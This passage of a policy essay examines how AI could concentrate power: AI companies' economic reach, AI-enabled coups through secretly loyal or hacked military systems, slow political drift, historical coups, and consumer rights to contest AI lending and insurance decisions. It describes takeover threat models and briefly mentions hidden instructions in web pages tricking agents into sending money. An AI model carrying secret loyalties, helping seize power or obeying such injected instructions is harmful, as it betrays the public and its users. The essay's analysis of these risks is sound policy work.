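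Kulveit and colleagues offer the tobacco industry as an example of economic power shaping policy and culture. The industry's money delayed the reaction against smoking for decades but didn't prevent it. In 1998 the industry agreed to pay 46 American states more than $200 billion over 25 years, and many countries have since banned smoking in bars and offices.

Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Walmart, the largest by revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or 0.6% of the roughly $110 trillion total. If a company that size grew 20% a year while everyone else's income stayed the same, it would take about 28 years to match the rest of the world combined. If its revenue doubled every year, it would take a little over seven. The 0.6% figure overstates Walmart's share of the economy, because much of its revenue goes to suppliers and GDP counts only the value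 each company adds.

A company doesn't need half the world's income to have a lot of influence in one country, so that figure is a better guide to global dominance than to political power at home. Some AI companies might reach it faster than any retailer or bank could. Hadshar estimates that the world spends around $50 trillion a year on human labour, and a developer with a monopoly on AI that could replace most workers might collect a good part of that. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. No bank or insurer has a similar share of anything comparable. An AI company is therefore more likely than JPMorgan to gain extreme power, which is part of why banks' dependence on their AI suppliers matters.

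### A sudden seizure or a slow drift

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that power could change hands in days, without a slow build-up of economic advantage. Hadshar's profile describes three ways that someone might gain control of military AI systems. A head of state might have them trained to obey him personally instead of the law. An AI company's leaders might give them a secret loyalty, which each generation of systems could pass to the next. A country or company with a large lead in hacking might break into many systems at once.

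A coup doesn't need a large force. Hadshar cites one by 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and one by ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Small groups have succeeded by convincing everyone else that they had already won. AI could help with that deception and replace some of the soldiers who might refuse.

A slow concentration of power is harder to notice. In the interview, Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections. The parties choose their candidates with help from AI systems built by big technology companies, and the systems favour people the companies like. Most voters have no job and pick whoever offers the best handouts. They are getting richer and don't object, while a few company owners decide foreign policy and investment out of public view.

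Davidson puts more weight on seizures of power, while Hadshar puts more on money and on people's ability to understand events. The evidence on banks, courts and insurers matters more if power concentrates gradually than if someone seizes it. A coup could succeed even in a country with fierce competition among lenders and generous rights of appeal, so better credit markets would do little to prevent one. If power concentrates gradually, it matters a great deal whether people can still contest decisions and see how institutions make them.

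Slow adoption by institutions protects less against either version than it seems to. The military's habit of buying technology slowly makes Hadshar more worried, because an organisation that has adopted little has had no practice in vetting it. If a war or a race with a rival then forces it to adopt technology quickly, it will do so badly. A court that had spent years testing small tools would be better prepared than one that had refused them all until its budget collapsed.

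### Who helped and who refused

Banks, courts and officials have faced people trying to seize power before. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, who ran agricultural credit banks in East Prussia, tried to overthrow Germany's elected government with the help of a general and a brigade of irregular troops. All but one of the generals the defence minister consulted advised against fighting the rebels, so the ministers fled Berlin.

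In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966), then a senior official at the Chancellery, says he took away the official stamps in his overcoat because he remembered how bare the decrees of an earlier revolution had looked without a stamp. A man accompanied by two soldiers carrying grenades asked him to work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, and left the building. Most of the ministries' top officials stayed loyal too, and a general strike shut down Berlin's traffic, gas and water. The central bank refused to pay the rebels, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive. Kapp gave up within five days.

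Kapp, who led the coup, ran credit banks, and another bank helped to stop him. The refusals depended on people who understood what was happening. Payment software that obeyed anyone with the right credentials would have paid him. On the other hand, software can't be threatened with a grenade, and a payment system designed to check whether an order was lawful might have resisted better than a nervous clerk.

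Brecht also noticed a limit to this kind of resistance. In 1920 the officials were defending the constitutional president against rebels. But in 1933 the constitutional president appointed Hitler chancellor, so an official who refused to serve would have been defying a lawful government. Slow drift would raise the same difficulty at every stage, since each change would probably be legal and none would look like the moment to resist.

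German courts had already helped Hitler by then. In 1924 a Munich court gave him the minimum sentence of five years for his own failed coup, and he was free before the end of the year. Large companies also had ties to his party. In *Betting on Hitler*, Ferguson and Voth found that one in seven firms, including a large proportion of the biggest, had substantive links to it. In an earlier version, they calculated that the connected firms made up more than half of the Berlin stock exchange by value. Shares in firms that supported the movement outperformed others by 5% to 8% between January and March 1933. This shows that investors expected those firms to profit from Hitler's rule, but not that the firms put him in power.

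More recently, courts have both helped and checked leaders seeking more power. In El Salvador in 2021, legislators allied with President Nayib Bukele replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber. A few months later the new judges ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, which earlier rulings had forbidden, and he won it in 2024. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, and parliament voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. It credited the failure of martial law partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI systems given the same orders might carry them out in full.

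### Whether rival incumbents would resist

When many entrenched institutions share power, no single ruler holds it, and most of those institutions would lose if one emerged. The American banks that block outside AI agents from customers' accounts are partly protecting deposits on which they pay little interest, but the barrier can still hold back an AI company. A bank strong enough to overcharge its customers may also be strong enough to refuse a president's unlawful order. Breaking up every incumbent would help borrowers but might leave fewer organisations able to refuse such orders.

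Hadshar takes this objection seriously but gives two reasons why powerful people might not act. They may not be able to tell ordinary collusion from a change that would shut them out for good. They may also not much mind being shut out, because returns to capital could be so high that anyone who already owned a lot would become extremely rich.

Another weakness is that a government can deal with rich opponents one at a time, as Russia's did in the 2000s. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who had funded opposition parties. Courts convicted him, and the state used tax claims to take over most of his oil company, Yukos. Most other tycoons stayed out of politics afterwards. Russia's many large companies did little to restrain the president once the courts stopped protecting them.

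Some critics object to an earlier step in the slow version, the assumption that people will put up with it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and resistance that usually accompany big technological changes. People also respond to what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI is taking power could lead to protests, strikes and new laws before much power had shifted.

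This is a good criticism of any forecast that assumes events will unfold smoothly, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Jedlička expects the conflict itself to be disruptive, and a frightened public may support a leader who promises order. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth. The two sides disagree about which feedback is stronger, and neither has measured it.

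*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, makes a simpler reply: people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is true of democracies for now, and elected governments have repeatedly changed the rules on credit and insurance. However, Kulveit and Hadshar both describe futures in which people keep the vote but it no longer decides much. Evidence on whether governments still do what majorities want when large AI companies want something else would help settle the question.

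### The same shock in different places

A large economic shock can shift power in different directions in different places. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) takes an example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed 30% to 50% of Europeans in the fourteenth century, which made workers scarce and raised wages. Workers in Western Europe gained power and feudalism weakened, but lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger.

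Nagar and Eaves oversimplify when they write that Western lords did not cap pay. England passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their pre-plague level, but employers competing for workers kept breaking it. Lords in both regions wanted much the same thing but differed in whether they could enforce it.

AI may make labour plentiful, whereas the plague made it scarce, so workers would start from a worse position. Institutions could still greatly affect the result. In a small current example, JPMorgan can charge for access to bank data that British banks must give for free, even though the technology is similar.

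Nagar and Eaves expect AI to widen the differences between countries' institutions because it affects each sector differently, moves faster than the law, and reaches some countries much sooner than others, and because governments see it as posing different problems. They think institutions will diverge more the faster AI advances and the fewer places control it. If they are right, a country where courts and regulators already work well might absorb AI safely while another slides into autocracy. That would harm the second country but not the whole world, unless the second country leads in AI. A group that captured its government might then gain power over other countries too.

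### Whether people could undo it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting it has to explain why the ways of correcting it would fail. In lending and insurance, correction has been slow but has often worked. British regulators stopped insurers from charging loyal customers more, and Allstate agreed to change how it used Colossus. Some corrections don't last, as with the American rule on bank data. These cases all come from countries where regulators and courts still had some independence, so they aren't evidence of what would happen once a government or company controlled those institutions.

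Kulveit and colleagues think the usual remedies could make things worse. If wages collapsed, people would want the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. The state would then hold economic power over citizens whose taxes no longer funded it, so solving the economic problem would leave people more dependent on politicians' goodwill. This is plausible, but pensioners already live largely on state payments and still have political power because they vote in large numbers. Their example suggests that dependence becomes dangerous mainly when elections have stopped working.

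Hadshar gives other reasons why an AI-backed regime might outlast earlier ones. People without jobs can't strike, and an uprising would have little chance against an automated army. A dictator's values could survive him in the AI systems that ran the government. Rivals helped bring down Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have none. Stead and Hobbs add that leaders have always needed generals and senior officials who might turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could replace those people.

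Most of these reasons depend on automating soldiers, police and senior officials, which we can't learn about from data on loans, lawsuits and insurance claims. Hadshar is sceptical of predictions that such a regime would last for ever, because things tend to change in ways nobody has thought of, but she thinks it would be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years.

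## Rights and duties that would keep these systems open to challenge

When an American company settles a consumer class action, people often have to send in a form to collect their money. In a 2019 study, the Federal Trade Commission found that in the median case only 9% of people notified did so. Contesting a loan decision or an insurer's refusal takes more effort than sending in a form. One useful test of any law or proposal is therefore whether it gives someone outside the institution a practical way to contest, reverse or escape a decision.

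### What a refusal letter can do

American lenders must give rejected applicants reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a requirement that the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) quotes.

Lenders that use machine learning still have this duty, though the official guidance on it is unsettled. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), which dealt with complex algorithms. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new circular from May 2026, but his description is so close to the withdrawn one that he may have confused the two. The duty applies either way because it comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB left this part alone when it rewrote the regulation in April 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal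 Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, which represents consumers.

A letter like this helps an applicant find a mistake, but it may not tell her how to get a loan. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 8%, and its model estimates her risk at 11%. The letter lists a missed payment and a high card balance. She proves that she never missed the payment, which lowers her estimated risk to 9%, and the lender refuses her again. Paying down the card alone would also have lowered it to 9%, while correcting the record and paying down the card would have lowered it to 6%. Models that look for combinations of factors will produce more cases like this, so a letter that gave the cutoff and the effect of each change would be much more useful.

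Bank examiners can look at the whole model. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining banks' use of AI. It covers credit decisions but sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Lenders must already explain refusals, so the audits would probably add more than the guarantee, and they would also help people who never complain.

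### Harm to a group without intent

An applicant can't tell from her rejection letter whether a model refuses people like her more often than it needs to. For almost 50 years, Regulation B addressed this problem through its disparate impact rule. A policy that looked neutral could be illegal, even if no one intended to discriminate, if it harmed one race or sex much more than others. The exception was a policy that met a legitimate business need that a less harmful policy couldn't reasonably meet.

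The CFPB removed this test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. A neutral criterion now violates the regulation only if the lender meant it to stand in for something like race. Under the old test, members of group B in the earlier example could have asked whether another model would predict default equally well while refusing fewer of them. Now they would have to prove that the lender meant to exclude them, which is hard to show when the lender did not choose how the model combines its inputs.

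The CFPB argues that the Act's text doesn't provide for disparate impact. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted disparate impact. Lenders also object that the test pushes them to take race into account, an argument the Mortgage Bankers Association makes in its suit against New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

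Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule, one filed in Washington in May by the National Fair Housing Alliance and the other in October by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Judges don't have to accept the bureau's reading of the Act. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but car-loan applicants may have to rely on state law. The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before the rule took effect (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026), so most disparate-impact enforcement already fell to private plaintiffs and states.

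### A clinician's name on the refusal

Several states limit how insurers may use AI to refuse care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary, and to base it on the patient's own circumstances. In September 2025, Texas went further by barring automated systems from making such a refusal, even in part, and letting the state insurance commissioner inspect how insurers use them.

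These laws leave out many patients. Federal law stops states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover roughly two-thirds of workers with job-based insurance. Medicare Advantage also falls mostly under federal rules.

Requiring a human to make the decision doesn't guarantee that they think much about it. The plaintiffs suing Cigna rely on an older California law that already required individual review, and Cigna's doctors signed the refusals. A rule that made insurers record whether the reviewer had opened the patient's file would be easier to enforce than a general requirement for human review.

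Outside review helps patients more, particularly where it happens automatically, as in Medicare Advantage. Extending automatic review to federal marketplace plans might not cost much. Based on the appeals that insurers rejected in 2024, outside reviewers would have received at most about 560,000 cases. At an assumed $500 each, those would cost up to about $280 million a year. The cost would rise if AI tools led more patients to appeal, but insurers would then have more reason to get their first decisions right.

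Colorado instead requires life insurers and, since 2025, car and health insurers to set up controls so that their outside data and models don't discriminate unfairly by race. Insurers owe this duty to the regulator, so customers can't enforce it themselves, but it could catch a fault like the one Obermeyer found, which no single patient could have seen.

### European rules that start in December 2027

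The European Union's AI Act classes several of these uses as high-risk, including judging whether a person is creditworthy, assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance, and helping judges research or apply the law. Software like Learned Hand would probably count as high-risk if a European court used it, but a tool that only scheduled hearings would not.

Under the EU AI Act, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to test and document them, keep records of how they run, and design them so that a person can oversee them. Lenders, life insurers and health insurers will have to assess the effect on people's rights before using such a system, and tell people when they use it. The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part AI played in decisions that seriously affect them.

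The main duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules class as high-risk, so it probably has little effect until December 2027.

Europeans already have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect in 2018. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In a 2025 case, a phone company had refused an Austrian customer after an automated credit check, and the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the check had used her data. Few people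 would go to that court over a phone contract of €10 a month, as she did.

### Agents that answer to the user

An AI agent could make many of these rights easier to use by reading the letter, noticing the deadline and filing the appeal. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect the first successful agents to be "platform agents", controlled by a large technology company and serving its interests. Such an agent learns more about its user over the years, which makes it harder to leave. They would prefer "agent advocates", which would run on the user's own device or in a private cloud and act only for the user.

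They propose three measures:

- Governments would give the public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, so an advocate's maker wouldn't depend on a company the advocate might hurt.
- Shared standards would let agents deal with each other safely. Credentials would show who answers for an agent, and clearinghouses would watch transactions for fraud and collusion.
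- Competition regulators would stop platforms from blocking agents, and might require platforms to offer them an API.

The paper is about companies like Google and Amazon, but the third measure would matter most to a bank customer. BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports that some of Canada's largest banks have joined the American banks in blocking these agents.

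Standards might also help with the problem in Anthropic's office market, where people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a user could tell her agent to deal only with agents of equal ability. That could work for selling a bicycle, but a patient can't refuse to deal with her insurer just because it has a better model.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody can yet guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company might start out serving its users and later stop. In *Building Consumer Agency*, Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, calls for agents to have a strong "duty of loyalty". Lawyers and trustees already owe a similar duty to the people they serve. If the law imposed it on an agent's supplier, a user could sue if the supplier took a secret commission for steering her to a worse loan.

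To challenge an AI agent's choices, a user first has to find out about them. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) points out that users often can't see the choices that matter most, such as which options the agent left out. An agent that lost her 1% of the value at each of ten steps would cost her nearly 10%, though no single step would look wrong. Independent testers could check for this by giving different agents the same task and planting a better deal for them to find.

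### A public agent, and what happened to Direct File

Krier's vouchers would pay private suppliers, but a government could also run an agent itself. In *Agents for the few, queues for the many*, Jordan and a co-author propose doing both for public services. An "Agent Power of Attorney" would let agents on an approved list sign forms for people, and the state would pay a fixed fee for each successful application. A company paid this way would have reason to prefer easy applications. Jordan also worries that a slow approval process could leave weak agents on the list while richer people bought better ones elsewhere.

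Jordan wants a public agent from the start, because private suppliers might otherwise capture the scheme. The example is Direct File, a free tax-filing service from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 2002 tax software companies agreed to offer free versions of their software to many taxpayers, and the IRS agreed not to build its own. By 2019 only 2.4% of the roughly 104 million people who qualified used the free versions. The IRS dropped its promise that year and launched Direct File in 12 states in 2024. Nearly 300,000 people used it in 2025, when it covered 25 states, and users rated it highly. That November the IRS told states that it would not offer the service in 2026.

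A public agent that appealed insurance refusals would probably face similar opposition from insurers. It would also have to challenge the government, since Medicare and Medicaid refuse claims too. An independent body with its own funding set by law would be harder to close than Direct File was. The IRS published much of Direct File's code, so a state or charity can still build on it.

### Bargaining over data as a group

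One customer who withholds her data from a lender with a million customers has no bargaining power, but if 300,000 withheld theirs together, the lender's models might get noticeably worse. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that trusted intermediaries bargain for large groups over payment, reporting and permitted uses. They focus mostly on journalists, researchers and artists, whose work AI companies copy at almost no cost, but they would include consumers too.

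Competition law can treat sellers who agree on terms as a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create "safe harbours" for such groups. Regulators would have to word these carefully, or large lenders could use them to pool data against their customers.

Australia has tried something close to this with news. In 2021 it passed a law that could force Google and Facebook into arbitration if they didn't reach deals with publishers, and the competition regulator let small newspapers bargain together. The deals were reportedly worth more than A$200 million a year. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals, because it had decided it could do without news.

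Bank customers can withhold less data than newspapers can, because a bank records their payments as it processes them. Injured people and their lawyers are in a better position because they could pool records of what insurers paid. This would give them some of the settlement data that only repeat players have now, though confidentiality clauses would make pooling harder.

### A right to send an agent

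A legal right to use an agent would answer the banks more directly. An institution would have to let an identified agent do anything the customer could do herself online. It could check the agent as strictly as it checks her, but couldn't charge extra. American law is unclear on whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent use her account. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from using customers' Amazon accounts. For agents used in court, the right would also have to override the licensing laws that worried Upsolve.

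The strongest objection is the risk of fraud. A web page or invoice can contain hidden instructions that trick an agent into sending money to a thief, and the bank might not notice anything unusual. People are easy to trick too. British customers lost about £450 million in 2024 to scams in which they sent the payment themselves.

Britain kept fast payments but changed who pays for the fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of these scams up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the customer bears the losses from using an agent. A right to use an agent could include a rule like Britain's that charged losses to whoever was best placed to prevent them, often the agent's supplier. But the supplier would need enough money or insurance to pay, which would keep some small companies out of the market.

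### Who can afford the rules

Suppose testing and documenting a credit model costs any lender $1 million a year. That comes to $2 a loan for a bank that makes 500,000 loans a year and $250 a loan for one that makes 4,000. The small bank could buy a model from a vendor that spreads the cost over many customers, but then more banks would make the same mistakes.

The GDPR gives some support to this worry. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, in the week after enforcement began, sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both effects had mostly faded by the end of 2018, though not in advertising. Another group of economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of apps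 and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the apps that left may have misused people's data.

Rules that mainly burden incumbents can also help newcomers, as happened with American mortgages and Britain's data-sharing scheme for small businesses.

The CFPB's 2024 rule on account data exempted small banks, so their customers would have gained nothing from it.
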